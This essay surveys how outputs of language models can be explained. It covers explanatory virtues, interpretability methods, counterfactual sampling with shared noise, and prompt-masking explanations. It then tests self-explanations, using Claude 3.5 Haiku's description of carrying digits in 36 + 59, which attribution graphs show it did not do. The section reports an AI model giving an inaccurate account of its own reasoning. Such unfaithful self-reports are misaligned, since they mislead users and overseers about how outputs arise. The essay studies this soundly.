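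Another virtue is being hard to vary, which is meant to exclude explanations that people can adjust to fit anything. In Greek myth, winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. This predicts that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, since Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But anyone could also replace Demeter with another god and keep the same predictions. The explanation from the tilt of the Earth's axis has no part that can be replaced this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would improve its accuracy by more than it adds in complexity. Several incompatible explanations could meet this test, because it compares each one only with slight variations of itself.

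They also take from the philosopher Samuel Schindler a test for additions that merely rescue an explanation from awkward data. An addition H is ad hoc if it makes those data more probable, but the original explanation A and background theory K make H less probable. The degree to which it is ad hoc is Pr(H) − Pr(H|A,K), which can never exceed Pr(H). If a researcher posited a secret instruction with a prior probability of 0.1%, the score would be at most 0.001. The wildest additions would therefore look the least ad hoc, so their low prior probability has to rule them out instead.

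### How existing methods compare

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods by how far each one takes the virtues into account:

- Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and lets the model's behaviour on one typical member stand for the whole group. Researchers can test the result and make it as simple as they like, but it does not describe causes.
- Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers judge them mainly on accuracy and simplicity. Some features have little effect on the model's output, so people could change them freely, and the explanation may be easy to vary.
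- Circuits describe causes, and researchers can test them by intervening. But most studies look at one circuit at a time, and no general laws say which circuits a network will contain or how they are related.
- Compact proofs turn an explanation found by another method into a mathematical proof that the model performs at least at a certain level. A better explanation guarantees a higher level or takes less computing to check.

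Compact proofs rate highest because they reward accuracy and simplicity, and they generally need a causal explanation to give a useful guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. The guarantee is also about performance over many inputs, so it doesn't by itself explain why the model gave a particular output.

The ratings describe which virtues a method rewards, not how often its explanations are true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to pay more attention to unification, and point out that models reuse induction heads for many tasks. But unification can also mislead. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit for names and lists that covered both tasks well, although it combined mechanisms that seem to be largely separate.

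### Background knowledge as a filter

In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose background knowledge eliminates 990 false ones before any testing. Nine false candidates remain, and on average fewer than one of them passes. The chance that a passing explanation is true rises from 2% to about 69%. Without a filter like this, researchers would spend most of their time on explanations that fit by luck.

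Conspiracy theories show why fit with the data is not enough. They often explain odd details that the official story leaves out and connect them to one hidden cause, so they do well on several virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fault them chiefly for their complexity. Many also conflict with background knowledge about how well people keep secrets.

The filter depends on the knowledge behind it. If the true explanation is among the 990 candidates it eliminates, testing the remaining ten will not find it. This could easily happen with neural networks, because people tend to look for the concepts they would use themselves. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe an image model, CLIP, that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of things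 and to written words. Someone who assumed that a model recognizes an object by its appearance would not have looked for them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this risk seriously. They distinguish concepts that people don't yet have but could learn, such as CLIP's mixture of pictures and words, from "alien concepts", which people could never understand. If a model relies on alien concepts for something important, an explanation in human terms could fit our background knowledge perfectly and still be false. The weaker form of their "principle of explanatory optimism" is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They present this as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

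They also distinguish between two kinds of background theory, which suggests a partial remedy. Model theory concerns how networks learn and represent things, while domain theory concerns the subject matter, such as proteins. They argue that researchers always need model theory but only a little domain theory. By the same reasoning, someone explaining why a model said "Sydney" should give little weight to the fact that people often mistake a country's largest city for its capital, and much more to evidence about how similar models store facts.

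Background knowledge also works better as a basis for an explanation's prior probability than as a test the explanation must pass. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if an explanation is true than if it is false will raise a prior of 1% to 91%, but no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

### Concepts, purposes and pluralism

Researchers can't avoid the problem by doing without background theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that a model combines its features by simple addition and that only a few are active at a time. They conclude that the best explanation depends on which concepts the interpreter has and finds easy to use, and on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more exact explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. The measure of exactness is also a choice, so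 their "≈" has no single meaning.

This dependence is compatible with a factive standard as long as it affects only which true explanation to give and how much detail to include. It fits less well with the idea that all researchers are trying to uncover a single ur-explanation.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want researchers to judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than search for one true division that mirrors the network's "real" structure. Biologists, for example, can describe a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other.

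Two of the three tests still depend on truth. Causal understanding requires getting the causes right, and an intervention that relies on a false claim about causes will eventually go wrong. Using prediction alone is risky, because a false explanation can predict ordinary outputs perfectly. In the biological example, both descriptions can be true because they are at different levels of detail. The two interpretations of N4 conflict at a single level, so the example gives no reason to accept both.

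### Bringing different kinds of evidence together

Kästner and Crook are more concerned with how researchers find explanations. They criticize a "divide-and-conquer" strategy of choosing a separate method for each situation, such as LIME to explain a single decision. They want researchers to coordinate many methods, as biologists do, to work out how a whole system is organized. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) sets out a similar approach of dividing a system into functions, locating them in its parts, and putting the parts back together.

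Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers suspected that certain neurons detect curves, and they tested this in several ways:

1. They generated the images that activated each neuron most strongly.
2. They checked how the neurons responded to natural photographs.
3. They considered a rival explanation, that the neurons detect particular curved objects, and tested it with artificial curves. The neurons responded whatever the colour and whether or not the shape was filled in.
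4. They traced the connections back to the input and found that earlier neurons detect lines, which later ones combine into curves.
5. They built a curve detector with the same structure by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook regard the last step as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably fail. The test in the example with 1,000 candidates was not severe. If only one false explanation in 100,000 could have passed it, an explanation that passed would have had a 99% chance of being true, even without a filter. But matching responses may not be that severe a test by themselves, because a different design might have produced them too. The case for the curve detector is convincing mainly because the other steps had already excluded many alternatives.

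Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose a more formal requirement, that different methods with the same goal agree. If X and X̂ are two methods' explanations of the same output, they require

d(X, φ(X̂)) < ε

Here φ translates one explanation into the format of the other, d measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest difference researchers will tolerate. The methods must also give different explanations for different outputs, because methods that always return the same answer would agree on every output. Schuster and Boge discuss LIME, SHAP and heat maps that highlight parts of an image, and report that in some studies LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

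Agreement helps most when the methods make different kinds of mistakes. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose two methods each support 5% of the false explanations. If their mistakes are independent, both methods support 0.25% of the false explanations, and an explanation supported by both has a 29% chance of being true. If the methods always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 2%.

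Schuster and Boge accept that methods can agree and all be wrong. They therefore require each method to be consistent on its own before researchers compare it with others, which means it must explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. This requirement can conflict with the truth, depending on how much difference researchers tolerate between explanations of similar cases. For example, suppose two applicants to the invented bank each owe $30,000, but one earns $89,900 and the other earns $90,100. The bank approves both, but debt lowers only the second applicant's score, because the debt rule starts at an income of $90,000. A method that correctly reported this difference would look inconsistent.

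Researchers want explanation methods to agree because there is usually no independent way to check whether an explanation is right. But they can often test a mechanistic explanation by intervening on the part of the model it describes. If two methods agree that a neuron has no effect on the output, but switching it off changes the output, both methods are wrong.

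## What the model would have said: explaining an output drawn at random

An experimenter who switches off a neuron can calculate exactly how the model's probabilities change. But users usually see only one output, drawn at random from those probabilities. Since the same prompt could have produced a different answer, it is unclear what "It would have said something else if you had asked differently" means, or whether anything explains the answer the user got.

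A setting called the temperature controls how much the output depends on chance. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1, the imagined model answers "Sydney" 70.5% of the time. At 0.5, the gap between the logits of "Sydney" and "Canberra" grows from 1 to 2, and the model answers "Sydney" 88% of the time. At 0, the software always takes the top token. Anyone can then find out what the model would have said by running it on the changed prompt, so the dispute is only about temperatures above 0.

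### Two answers to the same question

Suppose a model assigns token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4 after a prompt, and it draws A. With a slightly different prompt, it would have assigned A 0.3 and B 0.7. How probable is it that the model would have output B with that prompt?

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, answers 0.7. On his view, we only have to run the model on the changed prompt, and it doesn't matter that A came out the first time.

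*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describe methods that change the prompt or the model but keep the random draw the same. With two tokens, A and B, we can think of that draw as a random number U between 0 and 1, where the software picks A if U is below A's probability and B otherwise.

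1. A came out, so U was below 0.6, and every value from 0 to 0.6 is equally likely.
2. With the changed prompt, A comes out only if U is below 0.3.
3. Half of the values from 0 to 0.6 are below 0.3, so the probability of B is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5.

If the model had drawn B, U would have been at least 0.6, and the changed prompt would have given B too. Over many runs, the fixed-noise method therefore gives B with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, the same as Beckers's figure. The two sides agree about how often the changed prompt produces B, but disagree about whether drawing A from the original prompt tells us anything about what the changed prompt would have produced.

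So 0.7 is how often the changed prompt produces B, and 0.5 is the share of runs producing A that would have produced B under the new wording with the same random draw.

### Keeping the luck the same

Real models choose among many thousands of tokens. Chatzi and Ravfogel's groups use the Gumbel-max method, which gives each token i its own random number gᵢ and picks

token = argmax [log pᵢ + gᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, and the gᵢ are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Each token's chance of having the highest total then equals its softmax probability. In the two-token case, A wins if g_B − g_A is less than log(p_A/p_B), and the probability that this difference is less than x is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A's probability is therefore 0.6 with the original prompt and 0.3 with the changed one. Every draw that gives A with the changed prompt also gives A with the original,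 so the probability that an original output of A stays the same after the change is again 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

The method has a property called counterfactual stability. A different token can replace the one drawn only if its probability has grown relative to that of the drawn token. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model chooses between tokens A and B and draws A, which has a probability of 0.6. A change then raises A's probability to 0.7. With the same noise, the model is certain to draw A again, whereas a fresh run would give B 30% of the time.

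Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator, so they can replay the same noise after changing a word. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and let the model write the rest again. The story diverged after a few words with new noise, but stayed the same for some time with the old noise. Even then, Maeve's story ended with a reunion with her lost love, while Lyra's had ended in regret. When they instead deleted "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words changed.

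Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and infer noise that could have produced it. At each position, they draw a total of logit plus noise for every token, with the highest total going to the token in the text, then subtract the logits to get the noise. They reuse this noise to work out what a modified model would have written. In one test, they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome. Of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 55% placed it in Rome after the edit. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

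### Why Beckers prefers a fresh run

Beckers objects that a method biased towards similar outputs makes it unnecessarily hard to find counterfactual explanations, which require a small change to the prompt to produce a very different output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the fixed-noise method always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that came out. In the example, it raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.5, so the chance of a different answer falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If a change counts as an explanation only when it gives at least a 60% chance of a different answer, the changed prompt no longer qualifies under the fixed-noise method.

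This objection is not enough by itself, because yielding fewer explanations would not be a fault if the fixed-noise answers were the true ones. Beckers argues, more fundamentally, that a model's probabilities do not determine what it would have output with the same random numbers. That depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, and many ways of doing so give the same probabilities.

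One of his examples shows how much this matters. In terms of colours, a prompt gives "red" a probability of 30%, "blue" 40% and "green" 30%, and the model outputs "blue". Changing the prompt makes the probabilities 40% for "red", 0% for "blue" and 60% for "green". The first two rows of the table are Beckers's figures. The last two follow from another common sampler, which lines up the tokens in some order and uses one random number to pick a point along the line.

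| How we work out the answer | "red" | "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model again | 40% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 35% | 65% |
| One number, order red, blue, green | 25% | 75% |
| One number, order blue, red, green | 100% | 0% |

For either prompt, a given colour would come up equally often with any of these samplers. Observing that the model said "blue" doesn't support the extra 5 points that Gumbel-max gives to "green".

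Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities alone cannot show which model of the sampling is correct. They defend their choice of Gumbel-max partly by its stability and partly by a result about a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In Thurstone's model, a person picks the option with the highest score after random noise is added to each score. If the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every option, and the choices among three or more options follow softmax, then that distribution must be Gumbel. This makes Gumbel-max a natural model to adopt, but it would still be false of a system that samples in some other way.

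Fresh runs can also mislead. Beckers imagines a system that picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, whichever of two prompts it receives. Assuming stability, the other prompt would certainly have produced the same number. A fresh run with the other prompt would produce a different number 99.9% of the time, but so would a fresh run with the original, because the prompt doesn't affect the probabilities. Anyone who looks for explanations by running a changed prompt therefore has to compare the results with repeated runs of the original.

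### Where similar outputs are useful

Keeping the noise the same can reduce the number of runs needed for a comparison. Suppose we want to estimate how much the changed prompt raises the rate of B, which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With separate noise, each pair of runs gives an estimate with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. With shared noise, the change either switches A to B, with probability 0.3, or does nothing, so the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. We therefore need fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision. According to Beckers, a follow-up study by Chatzi's group uses shared noise to compare different language models with fewer samples.

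Shared noise can also reveal patterns that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, which gave them 114 fictional people with incomes. The median income was the same for men and women. But when the researchers changed men to women and kept the noise the same, most of their incomes stayed the same or fell. When they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose.

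In other applications, the goal is similarity; for instance, a user may want to change a few words of a text and keep the rest as close as possible to the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely generated student writing resembles a reference text.

Beckers also proposes imposing stability without fixing any noise, by excluding the tokens that stability forbids and then drawing from the rest. In the two-token example, this gives B a probability of 0.7 if A came out, since B's probability has grown, and 1 if B came out. B's overall rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, but the changed prompt produces B only 70% of the time. The proposal can still help someone searching for similar outputs, but its figures don't match what any sampler with the model's probabilities would do.

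### Can anything explain why A came out rather than B?

Suppose for now that the draw is truly random. David Lewis argued in his 1986 essay *Causal Explanation* that we can explain a chance event by describing its causal history, but cannot explain why it happened rather than another possible outcome of the same chance process. If the model had produced B instead of A, the history up to the draw would have been the same. Lewis could explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford by citing an invitation from Monash University, but nothing in the history before the draw favoured A over B in that way.

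Wesley Salmon thought that once we know all the factors relevant to a chance event, and how probable they made it, there is nothing left to explain. Here the factors are the prompt and the weights, which gave the model's output a chance of 0.6. Salmon accepted that the same facts would have explained B if B had come out. But facts that would explain either outcome equally well do not explain why one came out rather than the other.

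Christopher Hitchcock's *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999) defends contrastive explanation of chance outcomes. Someone who asks why P happened rather than Q assumes that one of them happened. For Hitchcock, a factor can help explain why P happened rather than Q if it changes the probability of P given that either P or Q happened. Given that the imagined model says either "Sydney" or "Canberra", its association between Australia and Sydney raises the probability of "Sydney" from 12% to 73%, while the word "Australia" leaves that probability unchanged.

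Lewis and Hitchcock agree about some cases. If the model answers the same prompt with A on Monday and B on Tuesday, nothing in the prompt or weights differs between the runs, so neither can explain the difference under Hitchcock's test. The two disagree about how to explain a single run. If the original wording doubled the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.6, Hitchcock can say that the wording helps explain why the model produced A rather than B. A follower of Lewis would say that it explains only why A was more likely.

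The more cautious claim, that the wording made A more likely than B, is better supported. It is true, and anyone can check it by running both prompts many times. "A came out rather than B because of the wording" suggests that the wording mattered on this occasion, but A had a 30% chance even without it. Hitchcock could fairly reply that demanding more would rule out contrastive explanations of all chance events, including many in medicine. But a reader told only "because of the wording" can't tell which claim the explainer means, so the explainer should give the probabilities.

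### Random numbers that are not random

Computers usually simulate chance with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a value such as the time of day and produces numbers that look random. If the generator produced 0.41 in the two-token example, the model output A rather than B because 0.41 is less than 0.6. This explanation is true and contrastive. Lewis's argument no longer applies, because the history of a run that produced B would have contained a different number.

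Whether the wording made the difference now also has a definite answer. The changed prompt produces A only if the number is below 0.3, so it would have produced B with 0.41 and A again with 0.2. The probability of 0.5 then reflects only that we don't know the number.

But we learn almost nothing about the model from the fact that the number was 0.41. Beckers points out that if the time of day seeds the random number generator, then "What if the prompt had been different?" and "What if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?" can have different answers. He concludes that we should treat the draw as truly random, as computer scientists usually do when they interpret programs that use random numbers.

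This is the right choice for most questions about a model, since a developer wants to know how it behaves in general. But there are still facts about a particular run. An investigator with the software and the saved random numbers could replay an incident with one word of the prompt changed and learn whether that word made the difference. She would have to use the sampler that was running at the time, because replacing it with Gumbel-max could give her the wrong answer, as the table of colours shows.

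### Explaining how often an output has some characteristic

Another option is to stop explaining single outputs and explain how often a prompt leads to outputs of a certain kind. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, use a classifier to score each output for some characteristic, such as toxicity. Their method works as follows:

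1. Run the prompt many times and combine the scores, for example by taking their average or counting the toxic outputs.
2. If the result is above a chosen threshold, replace one word or sentence of the prompt with underscores and repeat the runs. Do this for each word or sentence in turn.
3. Report every replacement that brings the result below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words or sentences, starting with the smallest.

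For example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories varied, but their average sentiment was negative. Without "horrible", the average became positive, although many individual stories were still negative. So "horrible" explains the negative average, but nobody could say that a particular negative story would have been positive without it.

Explaining the rate of negative stories avoids the dispute about chance. The prompt and the weights determine that rate, even if each story depends on luck, so when two prompts have different rates, those rates have different causes on both Lewis's and Hitchcock's accounts. The explanation is also contrastive, because it compares the prompt's rate with the rate when part of the prompt is masked. It must also be true, and further runs can test it.

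Goethals and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In one task, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier judged whether each article leaned politically left, right or centre. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs with each model. Masking "RFK" reduced the number of right-leaning articles to 3 with Llama. With OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0, and masking the word "to" reduced it to 1.

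OLMo's articles had an average of 4.77 explanations per headline, close to the search's maximum of 5, and nearly all consisted of one word. This may be because a row of underscores anywhere in a headline changes what kind of text OLMo writes, whichever word they replace.

Ten runs is also a very small sample. The method counts a word as an explanation only if masking it results in fewer than 5 right-leaning articles in 10 runs. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking a word never makes any difference. Each word still has a 17% chance of passing this test, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the ten will wrongly appear to be an explanation. Chance could therefore account for a fall from 6 to 4, though a fall from 8 to 0 is much too large to dismiss in this way.

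A test on new headlines provides better evidence. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in headlines, and chose 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the figure fell to 31.4%. The words therefore seem to carry information about OLMo's behaviour, though the researchers did not check whether replacing other words would also have lowered the figure.

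The results for the other two tasks are weaker. Toxic outputs were rare, so the researchers ran each prompt 100 times. They then had another model write new prompts, each containing five given words. When the words came from the explanations, 3.0% of OLMo's outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3% when they came from anywhere in the most troublesome prompts. That difference is small relative to the variation in the results.

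In the third task, the model continued stories, and the method masked whole sentences. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences identified by the explanations lowered it to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement came from paraphrasing any sentence at all. The comparison slightly understates the value of the explanations, because 31.6% of the time the random sentence was also one that the explanations had identified.

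If a model leans the same way whatever the prompt, the method finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues consider this informative because it suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the wording. But their search stops after 60 seconds, so it can also find nothing because it hasn't yet reached the right combination of words.

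## Claude's account of its own arithmetic, and tests of self-explanations

The easiest way to get an explanation of an output is to ask the model for one. Researchers call these answers self-explanations, and checking one requires independent evidence of how the model reached its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, present such evidence for an addition problem. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59.

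Claude correctly answered 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. People learn this method at school, but evidence from inside the model pointed to a different one.

### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation with attribution graphs, which show which internal features contributed to an output and how they influenced one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that often stands for something a person can describe, such as "this number ends in 9". The graph for 36 + 59 had two main routes:

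- Rough size: features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
- Last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

Together the routes favour 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

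The middle feature on each route works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, show why the model needs this extra step. A feature becomes active when its total input is positive, and that total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. If f(a, b) is the total for the numbers a and b, then

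f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. So no feature can pick out sums of exactly 5 directly from the two numbers.

Claude also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems, as when it was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

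### Where Claude's account goes wrong

The explanandum is true, since Claude did answer 95. The explanans is partly false, and naming a foil shows which part.

| Question | Answer from the graph | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why 95 rather than 98? | The table entry for 6 and 9 gives a last digit of 5. | 6 and 9 make 15, so the last digit is 5. |
| Why 95 rather than 85? | The rough estimate put the sum near 92. | It carried the 1 and added it to 3 and 5. |

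Claude's answer in the first row is close to the truth. Its answer in the second row is false, because nothing in the graph carries a 1 or adds 3 to 5. It would fully explain the contrast if it were true.

The whole account does well on the standards that do not require truth. It fits what anyone who went to school knows about addition, and it makes the answer more probable. Someone who expected a small model to get such sums right 80% of the time might raise that to 99% after learning that it carries correctly. But learning about the two routes could raise it just as much, because any reliable method of addition gives 95. The model's mistakes would be better evidence of which method it uses. In 32 + 45 there is nothing to carry, so a model that failed to carry would still get 77, while one with a poor estimate of the size might output 67 or 87.

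Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a separate process. To check whether Claude had switched methods for the conversation, they also traced its answer of 95 there and found the same features as for the bare sum.

A self-explanation of this kind can also be true. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If Claude had explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would have been true but incomplete, because the researchers also found a shortcut that bypasses the Texas step. A reader could not tell from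 the wording alone that this explanation is true and the arithmetic one is false.

### The graph describes a stand-in

The graph also describes Claude only indirectly. Most neurons in a language model have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features imitate the output of Claude Haiku's MLP blocks. On average, 235 of these features are active for each token, and their imitation has a normalized error of 21.7%.

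To study a particular prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply what the features don't reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The result then matches the original model's output exactly, but the match isn't evidence for the graph, because the error nodes guarantee it.

The researchers simplify further by removing weak connections and grouping similar features by hand, so this mechanistic account contains idealizations like those in the debate about LIME. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words, but not why it moved. The features can also merge steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model with separate features for each layer had a chain of seven steps that all concerned Copenhagen, while the kind used for Claude put them all into the first layer. If the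 original model repeats the step, the shorter chain misdescribes how it works.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph for 36 + 59 on Claude itself, by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit route shut down and Claude answered 98, but the features for "the sum is near 92" stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit route.

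The better evidence against carrying is that the estimate stayed intact when the last digits were disrupted. If the tens digit had depended on a carried 1, it should have been disrupted too. The answer 98 does not itself count against carrying, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers, since reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

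More general tests of the method had mixed results. The researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the sum as one of their successes. The evidence that Claude uses the two routes is good, but the graph is weaker evidence that it does nothing else. The error nodes could hide some carrying, although it would be odd for the main method to leave no trace among the features.

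### Predicting the answers to changed questions

For most outputs, nobody has evidence of this kind. Researchers have therefore turned to counterfactual simulatability, a test that does not require knowing the true cause. It measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no questions that require some general knowledge. They changed the questions in seven ways, such as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". A predictor saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, first without and then with the model's explanation. The explanation was either a chain of thought written before the answer or a justification written afterwards.

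The explanations helped a lot when other language models were the predictors. The average gain was about 0.31 for a weaker model and 0.15 for a stronger one, which had predicted more of the answers correctly to begin with.

People gained much less. In a study with 28 participants, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If we treat the two rounds as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Yet participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

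Some explanations misled participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

The language model's predictions also matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no guesses. The model's gains from an explanation are therefore a poor guide to how much the explanation helps people.

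### Learning about the task instead of the model

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's behavior without revealing anything about the model. If a model explains that a passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, a reader can predict that the model will not give a founding date for the Eastern office. But the reader has mainly learned about the passage, and could make the same prediction about any competent model.

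*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, measured how often this happens. They paired 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages with other questions about the same passages, and a language model predicted how three smaller models would answer. Llama's chain of thought increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama, but also by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. So an explanation by a different model would have produced roughly three quarters of the gain, and at most the remaining quarter reflects something particular to Llama.

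Chains of thought did far better in this study than justifications written after the answer, which improved prediction by only 3 to 4 points. Quoting the sentence of the passage that had most influenced the answer improved prediction by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote such evidence in more fluent prose, the gain fell to about 2 points, so an explanation that reads better is not necessarily more useful for prediction.

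### CHIVE: testing explanations of unexpected behaviour

Predictions are a better test of an explanation when the behaviour is surprising, because general knowledge of the task is then less help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to collect such cases, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It works in four steps:

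1. A model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour, and collects new answers each time.
4. A judge assesses how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some code with a function randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The misleading names therefore explain why Gemma made the error so often rather than almost never. This explanation is factive and contrastive. Like Goethals and colleagues' explanations of toxic or biased outputs, it concerns how often an output occurs, and it does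 not show what happens inside Gemma.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and false only if it was at most 15. They then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to tell true claims from false ones. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and could use one of three tools:

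| Information available to the predictor | Score on 1,294 claims about Gemma |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 |
| Also a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Also a model that describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| Also a list of active features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the tools helped, and with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the predictor, the verbal descriptions lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

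One reason may be that the tools rarely report causes. The verbal descriptions often mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the true claims. In one case, Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a streamer the user had not mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. Since xqc is famous and the descriptions of Gemma's activations were about famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The explanation that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer fitted everything the predictor knew, but it was false.

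This result doesn't show that tools such as attribution graphs are useless. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would nearly be running the experiment itself. That rule excluded interventions like those that supported the two routes to 95.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

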